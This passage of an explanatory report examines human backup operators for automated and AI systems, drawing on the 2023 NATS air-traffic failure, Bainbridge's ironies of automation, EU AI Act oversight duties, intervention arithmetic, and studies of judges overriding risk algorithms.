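# Human backup operators for autonomous AI systems: reliability, skill loss and concentrated control

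## What a human backup operator is

Many automated systems rely on a trained person to step in when they fail. Airlines have pilots who can take over from the autopilot, nuclear power stations keep licensed operators in the control room, and robotaxi companies employ staff who help cars that get stuck. Psychologists have studied these jobs for decades, mostly in industrial plants and cockpits, because a person who seldom does the work may do it badly when the machine fails.

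On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, had to fall back on its staff. A computer at its Swanwick centre, which turns airlines' flight plans into data for controllers, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose a waypoint with the code DVL. DVL can mean Deauville, near the French coast, but in the airline's original plan it meant Devil's Lake, North Dakota. The software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it, so it raised an error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. A second computer took over, ran the same software on the same plan and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning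 System Failure* (2024), which outside experts wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator.

From then on, staff processed flight plans by hand. Using seven terminals, they could enter about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 the computer handled in a typical busy hour. They concentrated on aircraft already in the air, whose stored data would otherwise have gone out of date. NATS limited flights to what staff could manage, allowing 360 an hour from 11:00 and 30 an hour from 13:00. Engineers took more than four hours to find the fault. The panel knew of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure, but it disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

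A backup operator is a trained person who takes over from an autonomous system, or responds to its request for help, when it fails, stops or meets a case it cannot handle. An approver, by contrast, reviews every decision. For example, the European Commission's *Article 14* page on the EU AI Act says that an organisation using remote biometric identification (software that recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Because these people see every case, they practise checking matches daily, and their employer can work out from the usual volume how many of them to hire. The danger is that they start approving matches without checking them properly.

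A backup operator sees few of the cases, or none. The work comes rarely, often all at once, and consists of whatever the system could not do. So an organisation with approvers cannot assume it also has backup operators, because confirming ten thousand matches gives a person no practice at picking a face out of a crowd without the software.

### Four forms of the post

The most familiar backup operators, such as pilots and the safety drivers in test cars, sit inside the machine. In Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions, the standards body SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines the user as someone qualified and able to drive who is receptive to the car's requests to intervene and to evident failures of the vehicle. Being receptive is less demanding than watching,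 and a safety driver who must catch the car's unannounced mistakes has a harder job. SAE's definitions assume no such person at Levels 4 and 5, so the car must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple option, which is one reason to keep a pilot on board.

Remote assistants work at a distance and usually answer questions. SAE distinguishes them from remote drivers, who operate the vehicle themselves, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. At the robotaxi company Waymo, "fleet response" agents reply when the driving software cannot resolve a situation alone, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog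 built up, as Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). An agent who confirms a car's plan is much like an approver, except that the software selects which cases the agent sees, and most cars pass through junctions without human review.

Reserve staff run the service while the system is down. At Swanwick, they were the staff at the seven terminals who normally corrected the few flight plans the computer rejected. NATS's other control centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan. NATS told the CAA panel that matching 80% of the computer's output by hand would take about 200 more staff, working around the clock through the busiest seven months of the year, and would cost £10.75 million a year. It also said that so much manual typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted both points. Reserve staff like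 these can protect the most important part of a service, in this case handling aircraft already in flight. They will not keep all of it running, so a plan that relies on them should state the rate of work they can sustain.

The last form of backup operator is the engineer who repairs or restores the system, and the NATS case shows that a lot can depend on the order in which engineers arrive. NATS had four levels of support. A Level 1 engineer was always on site, covered 50 to 60 systems, and could do a first diagnosis and a reset. Level 2 engineers knew about five systems each, Level 3 engineers were the in-house design experts, and Level 4 was the manufacturer. Because 28 August was a public holiday, the Level 2 engineer was on call at home. NATS contacted the Level 2 engineer 34 minutes after the on-site engineer began checks, The Independent reported, and there was then trouble verifying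 the Level 2 engineer's login. Remote attempts failed, a full restart required someone in the building, and the journey took an hour and a half. NATS brought in Level 3 after more than three hours and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, after more than four.

Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it then needed less than 30 minutes to solve the problem. The flight plan that had caused the shutdown was still at the head of a queue in the message switch that feeds the computer, so each time engineers reconnected the two machines, the switch sent it again and the computer shut down again. Moving the message to another queue fixed this. NATS's engineers knew each machine well, but the fix required understanding the link between them, and the people who understood it worked outside the company.

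### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why these posts are hard to fill is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. Bainbridge groups these into monitoring the system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

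Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the job to begin with, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

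Taking over requires skills that operators stop practicing once a system is automated. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may perform like a novice and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that training.

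Even an operator who has kept every skill needs time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Taking over is also harder than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have the opposite. Bainbridge concluded, in what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

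Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a handful of studies, and it does not measure how often takeovers fail. Observational studies in colonoscopy and aviation have since linked routine automation or lack of recent practice to weaker unaided performance. Some steps of the argument can apply to a case when others do not. At Swanwick, her point about monitoring hardly mattered, because the computer detected its own trouble and shut down in plain view, which is close to her advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. All the difficulty came after the shutdown. Her point about knowledge fits the case well. NATS warned the panel that extra Level 2 engineers, hired only to be on site, might not keep up their expertise, because existing engineers acquire it through project work on the systems.

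The argument applies most fully to a backup operator who has not been needed for two years, and least to one who is called on often. Bainbridge acknowledged that an operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice. The same is true of a busy remote assistant, at least for the kinds of question that come up daily.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes between an expert who has not followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. A good briefing at the moment of takeover can help an expert who has not followed the situation, but it will do little for someone who has lost the skill.

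### Core logic, seed data and privileged access

Most backup operators work with the system as it is, or work around it. A repair may require changing the system itself, including its core logic or seed data. Core logic means whatever determines how the system acts: its code, its model weights (the numbers a trained AI model has learned), the standing instructions an AI model receives before every task, its thresholds and its permissions. Seed data means the data from which the system's behaviour is built or rebuilt, such as the first training examples, reference records and stored starting configurations. Both are working terms in this report, not standard vocabulary.

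Privileged access is the right to change a system's core logic or seed data, as opposed to using, steering or stopping the system. A safety driver doesn't need it to brake, nor does a remote assistant to tell a car to proceed or a clerk to type in a flight plan. In computer security, the term is broader and covers administrator rights of any kind.

Engineers often do need to change a system's core logic, though less often than one might think. The step that ended the NATS outage moved a single message and rewrote no code. NATS's engineers did change core logic afterwards, when they added filters to the message switch so that a similar flight plan could not bring down the computer again. Only Level 1 and Level 2 engineers at NATS may alter live systems, and the more knowledgeable Level 3 engineers must work through them. This takes extra time in an emergency, but there is a reason to accept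 the delay, since anyone able to rebuild a system can also use it for their own purposes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act puts duties on providers, who develop a system or place it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. Article 14 requires providers to design and supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and halt the system in a safe state. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias.

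The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to decide how to organise their own staff to do this. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

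Neither article contains a rule on maintaining competence. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage while an automated component is unavailable. Reactor operators in the United States, by contrast, must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. The articles also do not require a deployer to have people who can carry on the work after a halt, so a company could meet the duty to suspend a system and have nobody able to do the job without it.

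The European Union has also relaxed its duty on general AI knowledge. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The same law postponed Articles 14 and 26, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and new units of an unchanged model count as already on the market. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the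 design has not changed.

Neither article applies directly in some industries. Civil aviation is one, and the European Union added machinery in 2026. In these industries, the requirements for high-risk AI take effect only through each sector's own legislation, so an airline must consult aviation rules to find out what the law requires of its pilots.

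## Deciding whether to keep a backup operator

A backup operator makes a system safer only if they prevent more harm by correcting its failures than they cause by interfering with its sound decisions. An organisation can roughly estimate both amounts before it creates the post.

### The arithmetic

To put a failure right, an operator has to notice it, act before the harm happens and choose the right action. The fallback success rate, meaning the share of the system's failures that the operator puts right in time, is therefore a product:

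fallback success rate = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time × chance of acting correctly

The chance of acting in time applies only to failures the operator has noticed, and the chance of acting correctly applies only to those the operator acted on in time.

Suppose the figures are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the operator prevents harm in only about half of the failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 decisions, it fails 1,000 times in a million, and about 496 of those failures still cause harm with this operator. An employer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. A perfect alarm would raise the result to 0.56, while training that raised correct action from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.648.

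The system gets 999,000 of the same million decisions right. An operator who replaces one in every 2,000 of these with a worse decision adds about 500 errors. If each of these errors does as much harm as a system failure, keeping the operator brings no net benefit.

More generally, let *p* be the share of decisions in which the system fails, *s* the fallback success rate, *F* the harm from a failure that nobody corrects and *W* the harm from a wrongful intervention. The operator does more good than harm as long as wrongful interventions, as a share of sound decisions, stay below this level:

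break-even rate = (*p* × *s* × *F*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *W*)

With a fallback success rate of 0.504, the break-even rates are roughly these:

| The system fails once in | Wrongful intervention as harmful as a failure | A tenth as harmful | A hundredth as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| 10,000 decisions | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 100,000 decisions | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

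The more reliable the system, the fewer mistakes an operator can make and still add safety. If a software update cuts failures tenfold, an operator who used to add safety may start to reduce it without getting any worse at the job. The harm of a typical mistake matters just as much. Wrongly telling a car to wait at the roadside usually does little harm, so an employer can limit the operator to such actions to justify a post that would otherwise not be worth keeping.

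An operator can also spoil only those sound decisions they have a chance to override. A safety driver can grab the wheel at any moment, whereas a remote assistant acts only on requests. Suppose a system needlessly asks for help with one in 500 sound decisions, and the assistant answers a quarter of those requests badly. That already makes one wrongful intervention per 2,000 sound decisions. Making the system quicker to ask for help would catch more real failures, but it would also send the assistant more sound decisions.

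### Common-cause failure

Those figures hold only if the operator is equally likely to succeed whatever made the system fail, and often that isn't true. A power cut can stop a control computer and shut off the operator's screens. A broken sensor can mislead both the software and the person reading the sensor's display. A network outage can strand a robotaxi and cut its link to the remote assistant. These are called common-cause failures, in which a single event or shared weakness makes both the system and its backup fail.

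If such events account for a fraction *c* of the system's failures, the fallback success rate falls from *s* to (1 − *c*) × *s*. With *c* at 30%, the 0.504 in the example becomes 0.353, and the tolerable rate of wrongful interventions falls to about one in 2,800 sound decisions. This loss is easy to miss in drills, because a trainer who switches off the software usually leaves the screens, phones and lights on.

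Too many simultaneous requests can overwhelm a backup that is working normally, as in Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut. An operator who handles a single request well may have almost no chance of acting in time when a hundred arrive together. An estimate of the fallback success rate therefore has to assume how many failures will happen at once.

Nuclear engineers worry about the same problem in automatic equipment. In *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018), the International Atomic Energy Agency warns that a common-cause failure in a reactor's protection system might have unacceptable consequences if it coincides with certain plant faults. A diverse actuation system is a separate system of different design that can trigger protective actions if the main one fails.

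Shared weaknesses matter most when both layers are reliable. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. If just 5% of the first barrier's failures also disable the second, the pair fails about once in 20,000 demands, roughly fifty times as often. In the example, the same 5% would only lower the operator's chance of success from 0.504 to 0.479. For most human backups, the larger problem is that the person often fails even without a shared cause.

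### Where the estimates come from

Engineers have used published tables of human error to assess nuclear plants since the 1980s. The best known are from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one table, the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event is about 1 in 10 after ten minutes, 1 in 100 after twenty and 1 in 1,000 after thirty. Under THERP's rule for colleagues who influence each other, a checker who would err once in 100 alone, but who relies heavily on a colleague's judgement, will repeat that colleague's error about half the time.

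SPAR-H, a simpler method that Idaho National Laboratory produced for the same regulator in 2005, starts from error rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The analyst then multiplies these rates to allow for conditions such as stress, complexity and poor procedures. Barely adequate time multiplies them by 10 and extreme stress by 5, so together they raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 1 in 2.

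These numbers are less reliable than they look because they rest largely on expert judgement and on experience with reactor crews, who train often and follow written procedures. When researchers compared the predictions of such methods with the performance of real crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway, analysts using the same method sometimes reached quite different figures. For a remote assistant or an engineer on call for an AI system, the tables can indicate which conditions will hurt performance most, but the resulting figures are too uncertain to quote to three decimal places.

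Drills test an organisation's own people on its own equipment. Their main weaknesses are that participants know something is about to happen and that there are rarely enough drills. An operator who succeeds in ten drills out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty successes out of fifty would raise that lower limit to 94%, but only for the kinds of failure the trainers thought of.

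Incident records cover real failures, including ones that trainers did not anticipate. But smooth rescues may go unreported, and mistaken interventions often go unnoticed because nobody sees what the system would have done without them. Override studies compare the operator's action with what the system would have done, so they can supply some of the missing data.

None of these methods alone gives a reliable fallback success rate. Calculating the result with both a pessimistic and an optimistic figure for each factor is more sensible. If the backup operator is worth having only under the optimistic figures, the organisation does not yet have a good reason to rely on one.

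### Arguments for the post

The most common argument for keeping a backup operator is that no designer can foresee every case. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a firm keeps people involved in work that AI does better. The firm gives up some output today but has more skilled people available when the AI fails. The paper distinguishes the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Greater reliability, unlike greater capability, makes the firm less likely to need the fallback, which weakens this reason for keeping it.

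One objection to relying on an operator in cases the designers never foresaw is that those cases will usually be new to the operator too. Bainbridge's point about skill strengthens this objection, since the operator of a reliable system has had little practice even with familiar faults. The argument for keeping an operator is strongest when the person has general abilities that the system lacks, such as the ability to phone somebody or walk over and look, and when the rare failure would be severe. Greater reliability makes failures less frequent but not milder, so a failure expected once in twenty years can justify keeping an operator if it would kill hundreds of people.

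Another argument for keeping a backup operator is that people can keep a service going while the machine is down. The NATS outage supports this only for a small, vital part of the work, which the organisation has to identify in advance.

One reason to prefer a person to a second copy of the software is that the person's judgment can be independent of the software's errors. Some evidence for this comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screened calls using a tool that scored the risk to a child. A fault made some of the scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. They could probably do this because they had other information about the families. An operator who sees only what the software displays does not have this independence.

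Finally, a backup operator can be held responsible for what happens. In 2015, for example, Elon Musk said that Tesla's Autosteer had not reached the point where a driver could abdicate responsibility. Someone who must answer for a result has a reason to care about it, and people harmed by a decision may want a person to explain it. But being responsible does not give an operator more time or information, and critics of these roles say that organisations often assign the responsibility without providing either.

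### False assurance and cost

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale and others have long called for human accountability in automated decisions, and many governments have written it into policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also found that the policies create a false sense of security by assuming people can provide it. This lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who use them.

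Most of Green's evidence concerns people who review an algorithm's decisions, whom this report calls approvers. It applies less directly to a pilot or a reserve clerk, who can do the whole job without the software, but the point about incentives applies fully to them too. A manager who can point to a named backup operator will find it easier to get approval for a system that is not safe enough to run alone, even if that operator could do nothing in a real failure.

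Weak oversight may still be better than none, and it sometimes works, as it did with the Allegheny staff. Green does not propose simply removing people. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. For a backup operator, that means running the drills before the launch and being willing to delay it if the results are poor.

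A simpler objection to keeping backup operators is their cost. On the figures for NATS, the extra staff needed to do most of the computer's work by hand would have paid for themselves only if they prevented the entire loss from one outage like that of 2023 every seven to nine years. The usual reply is that this calculation leaves out harm to life and health. That is a fair reply where a failure can injure people, but a poor one where the main damage is delay and a faster repair would cost less than keeping staff in reserve.

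### Blame and the "moral crumple zone"

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can blame the human operator of an automated system for an accident the operator had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator then absorbs the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her main cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Staff had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked a further supply of water, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators, surrounded by alarms, believed too much water was flowing and shut the pumps off. The reactor went without adequate cooling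 for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

This was the most harmful kind of wrongful intervention, because the automatic system was doing the right thing. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but she asks why they did. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

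Elish sees the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and in a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

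Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already spent months on the causes by the time the accidents became public. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and it seems in hindsight that they could have stopped it.

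Elish studies a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, mostly in the United States, so her work does not show how often this happens. If a job description makes the operator responsible for preventing an accident, the employer should check that the operator has the information, authority and time to prevent it. Recording what the screens showed during a failure would also help investigators judge the operator fairly.

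### Nuclear plants: automatic protection first

Nuclear regulators have dealt with the shortage of time by not counting on the operator at the start. Under *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should keep the plant within safe limits for about the first 30 minutes after it indicates a need for protection, without relying on an operator to start, adjust or disable them.

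When designers claim an operator action, they rely on it in their argument that the plant is safe. Operators may still act during the first half hour, and ONR also considers what they might do then, but the safety argument should hold even if they do nothing useful. American practice is similar. Analysts work out how long operators would need for a particular action, and if operators would not have that much time, designers must automate the action or change the design.

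This arrangement avoids relying on a quick diagnosis by the crew, which is the weakest factor in the calculation. On THERP's figures, a crew is about a hundred times less likely to have missed the diagnosis after 30 minutes than after ten. The rule does not by itself prevent a repeat of Three Mile Island, where automatic protection started correctly and operators then turned it off. To guard against that, a plant also needs instruments that show operators why the protection is running, and procedures that make it hard to stop the protection too early.

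Few other industries can copy the rule exactly. A reactor's designers know which physical limits matter and can build equipment that keeps the reactor within them for half an hour. The makers of an AI system that handles legal claims or medical referrals may have no equivalent list of limits. They can still ask how long the system can go without a human response before it causes serious harm, and not rely on any operator who would need longer than that to respond.

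### EASA's study of flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having both pilots on duty. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

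The sleeping pilot in this plan is a backup for the one who is flying, and each part of the fallback success rate is a problem. Someone has to notice if the flying pilot becomes ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague in the next seat notices in about 90 seconds on average, and can pick up signs such as sweating, closing eyes or illogical inputs. The researchers judged that current sensors could not match this, especially when a pilot is only partly incapacitated.

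A backup pilot who has been asleep may not be able to help right away, because people think poorly just after waking. Earlier research found that this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants in one experiment struggled to follow the rule, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic. The other experiment, which had few participants, found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance after an interrupted rest.

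A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one scenario, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. However, crews handled an engine fire equally well in both arrangements, and pilots who expected a medical emergency to get worse and called their colleague early had a lighter workload than those who waited. The solo period lasted up to 150 minutes, which is longer than healthy pilots go on average between toilet breaks (a little more than two hours).

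These findings do not prove that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how much the manufacturers' planned systems would help, because the manufacturers had not shared the details. Their report also carries a notice that it expresses the contractor's opinion. EASA has nevertheless reached the same conclusion as the report for current cockpits. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Pilots' jobs depend partly on the answer, so the federation's view deserves less weight than the experiments.

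EASA now plans to develop the new cockpit technology and evaluate it in ordinary two-pilot flying, and to consider smaller crews only if it is shown to make those flights safer. Before removing a backup operator, other organisations could similarly install the replacement while the person is still in place and count how often each catches a failure that the other misses.

### Alternatives to a person

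A safe stop is a low-risk state that the system can reach without anyone's help, such as a car pulled over at the side of a quiet road. It removes the need for a person to act quickly and choose well. If a system detects 90% of its own failures and stops safely in 99% of those cases, it prevents the immediate harm in 89% of failures, compared with 50% for the operator in the example. The remaining failures include all those the system doesn't detect, which an operator who relies on its alarms will also miss.

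Stopping a system can itself do damage, as the NATS shutdown showed. A hospital ventilator or an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. Where a system can stop safely and a pause does little damage, an organisation usually needs only someone who can restart it later, rather than an operator who can rescue it in seconds.

A second independent system can respond faster than a person and never gets out of practice. A true safety system plays no part in normal operation. ONR compares it to a tightrope walker's net, which can be taken away without interfering with the walk. A monitor that shares sensors, software or training data with the system it guards may fail to be separate in practice, as the second computer at Swanwick did.

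Writing the software twice does not guarantee independence either. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification, ran each on a million test cases, and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. Two AI models trained on similar data could easily share mistakes for a comparable reason, so a buyer should ask for evidence of how often they fail on the same cases.

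The organisation can also have the system hold a case it cannot resolve, such as a benefits claim or an unusual payment, until a qualified person has time to review it. If delay ensured that the person acted in time, the fallback success rate in the example would rise from 0.504 to 0.63, and unhurried people would probably choose correctly more often as well. This works only if the system recognises the difficult case and waiting does little harm. The organisation also needs enough staff to clear the queue, because a claimant who waits three months for a decision may lose their home in the meantime.

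## Testing whether the operator does better than the system

An employer can test whether a backup operator makes better decisions than the system over all cases, or whether the operator makes good decisions in the cases the system gets wrong. Backup operators exist to handle those cases, but researchers who compare people with machines usually report only the overall result.

A person who is less accurate than the system overall may still be a useful backup, because they may make their mistakes on different cases. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right, while a person deciding the same cases alone would get 850 right. Those 850 could include 30 of the 50 cases the system gets wrong, along with 820 of the 950 it gets right.

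How much of that benefit the employer gets depends on who picks the cases:

| Cases the person decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 950 |
| All 1,000 | 850 |
| 50 drawn at random | 945 |
| 100 that the system flags as doubtful, 40 of them failures | 966 |
| Exactly the 50 failures | 980 |

Nobody can hand over exactly the 50 failures, because nobody knows in advance which they are. The realistic option is to flag doubtful cases, but the figure of 966 for this is optimistic because it assumes that the person does as well on flagged cases as on others. A case that is hard for the software may be hard for people too. If the person got only 60% of the flagged cases right among those the software would have got right, the total would fall back to 950 and the employer would gain nothing.

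### When failures are rare

Some operators pick the cases themselves, by watching the system and stepping in when something looks wrong. Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 decisions, and the operator spots 90% of the failures and wrongly suspects 5% of the sound decisions. In a million decisions, the operator spots 900 of the 1,000 failures and wrongly suspects 49,950 of the 999,000 sound decisions. If they act on every suspicion, they intervene 50,850 times and are right 900 times, or 1.8% of the time.

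Catching more failures would hardly change this. Sound decisions so heavily outnumber failures that even an operator who caught every failure would be right in less than 2% of interventions. To be right in half of interventions while still catching 90% of failures, the operator could wrongly suspect only about one in 1,100 sound decisions.

A low success rate is acceptable if stepping in has little downside, for example if the operator only takes a second look. But if each needless intervention makes a sound decision worse, this operator spoils about 55 decisions for every failure caught. The interventions then do more harm than good unless a failure does at least 55 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

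The same person does much better with filtered cases. If one in five of the cases they see is a failure, and their error rates stay the same, about 82% of their interventions will be right. An employer can therefore gain more by improving how cases reach the operator than by finding a more accurate operator.

### Meehl's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas generally did as well or better, but Meehl thought a person should sometimes overrule them. For example, if a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

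The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. Broken legs are also so rare that whoever built the formula had no reason to include them. Meehl doubted that clinicians often have information this good. Much of what seems to justify an exception is a hunch, or a fact that the formula already takes into account. A person who overrides the formula every time an exception seems justified will probably do worse than the formula.

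If Meehl was right, overrides should help when the person knows something important that the system doesn't, and otherwise they should mostly do harm. A 2009 study of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, summarised in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), offers some support. Small manual adjustments to the software's forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. A likely reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when the number merely looks a bit off to them.

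### Bail judges and hiring managers

The most careful study of overrides is about bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received a report on each defendant with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again before the case ended. The report also recommended detention, release, or release with conditions, and the judges could ignore the recommendation.

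Judges release different shares of defendants, so a simple comparison of outcomes would confuse strictness with skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with this by holding the release rate fixed. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% it scored as safest. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would match its result exactly, however strict or lenient the judge was.

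The researchers also could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released many defendants similar to those strict judges detained. The researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges made override decisions no better than random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

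An employer would have struggled to pick out that 10% of judges from their records. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. When asked what mattered in setting money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the weaker ones put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct among the people they released.

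Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive. The main result is firmer, but it comes from one city, and misconduct before trial is its only measure of the overrides. The law there required judges to consider only such misconduct, and the result held under several definitions of it.

Hiring managers showed a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers remained free to choose. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, for example, counted as an exception. An early version of the paper, covering 131 locations, reported that testing made new employees stay about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicant pools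 were similar.

That comparison is between managers, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays to get better workers, although the researchers looked for signs of this and thought it an unlikely explanation.

### Screeners with a faulty tool

In both of those studies, the tool worked as its designers intended. The Allegheny County child welfare case is closer to a backup operator's job, because the software there was failing.

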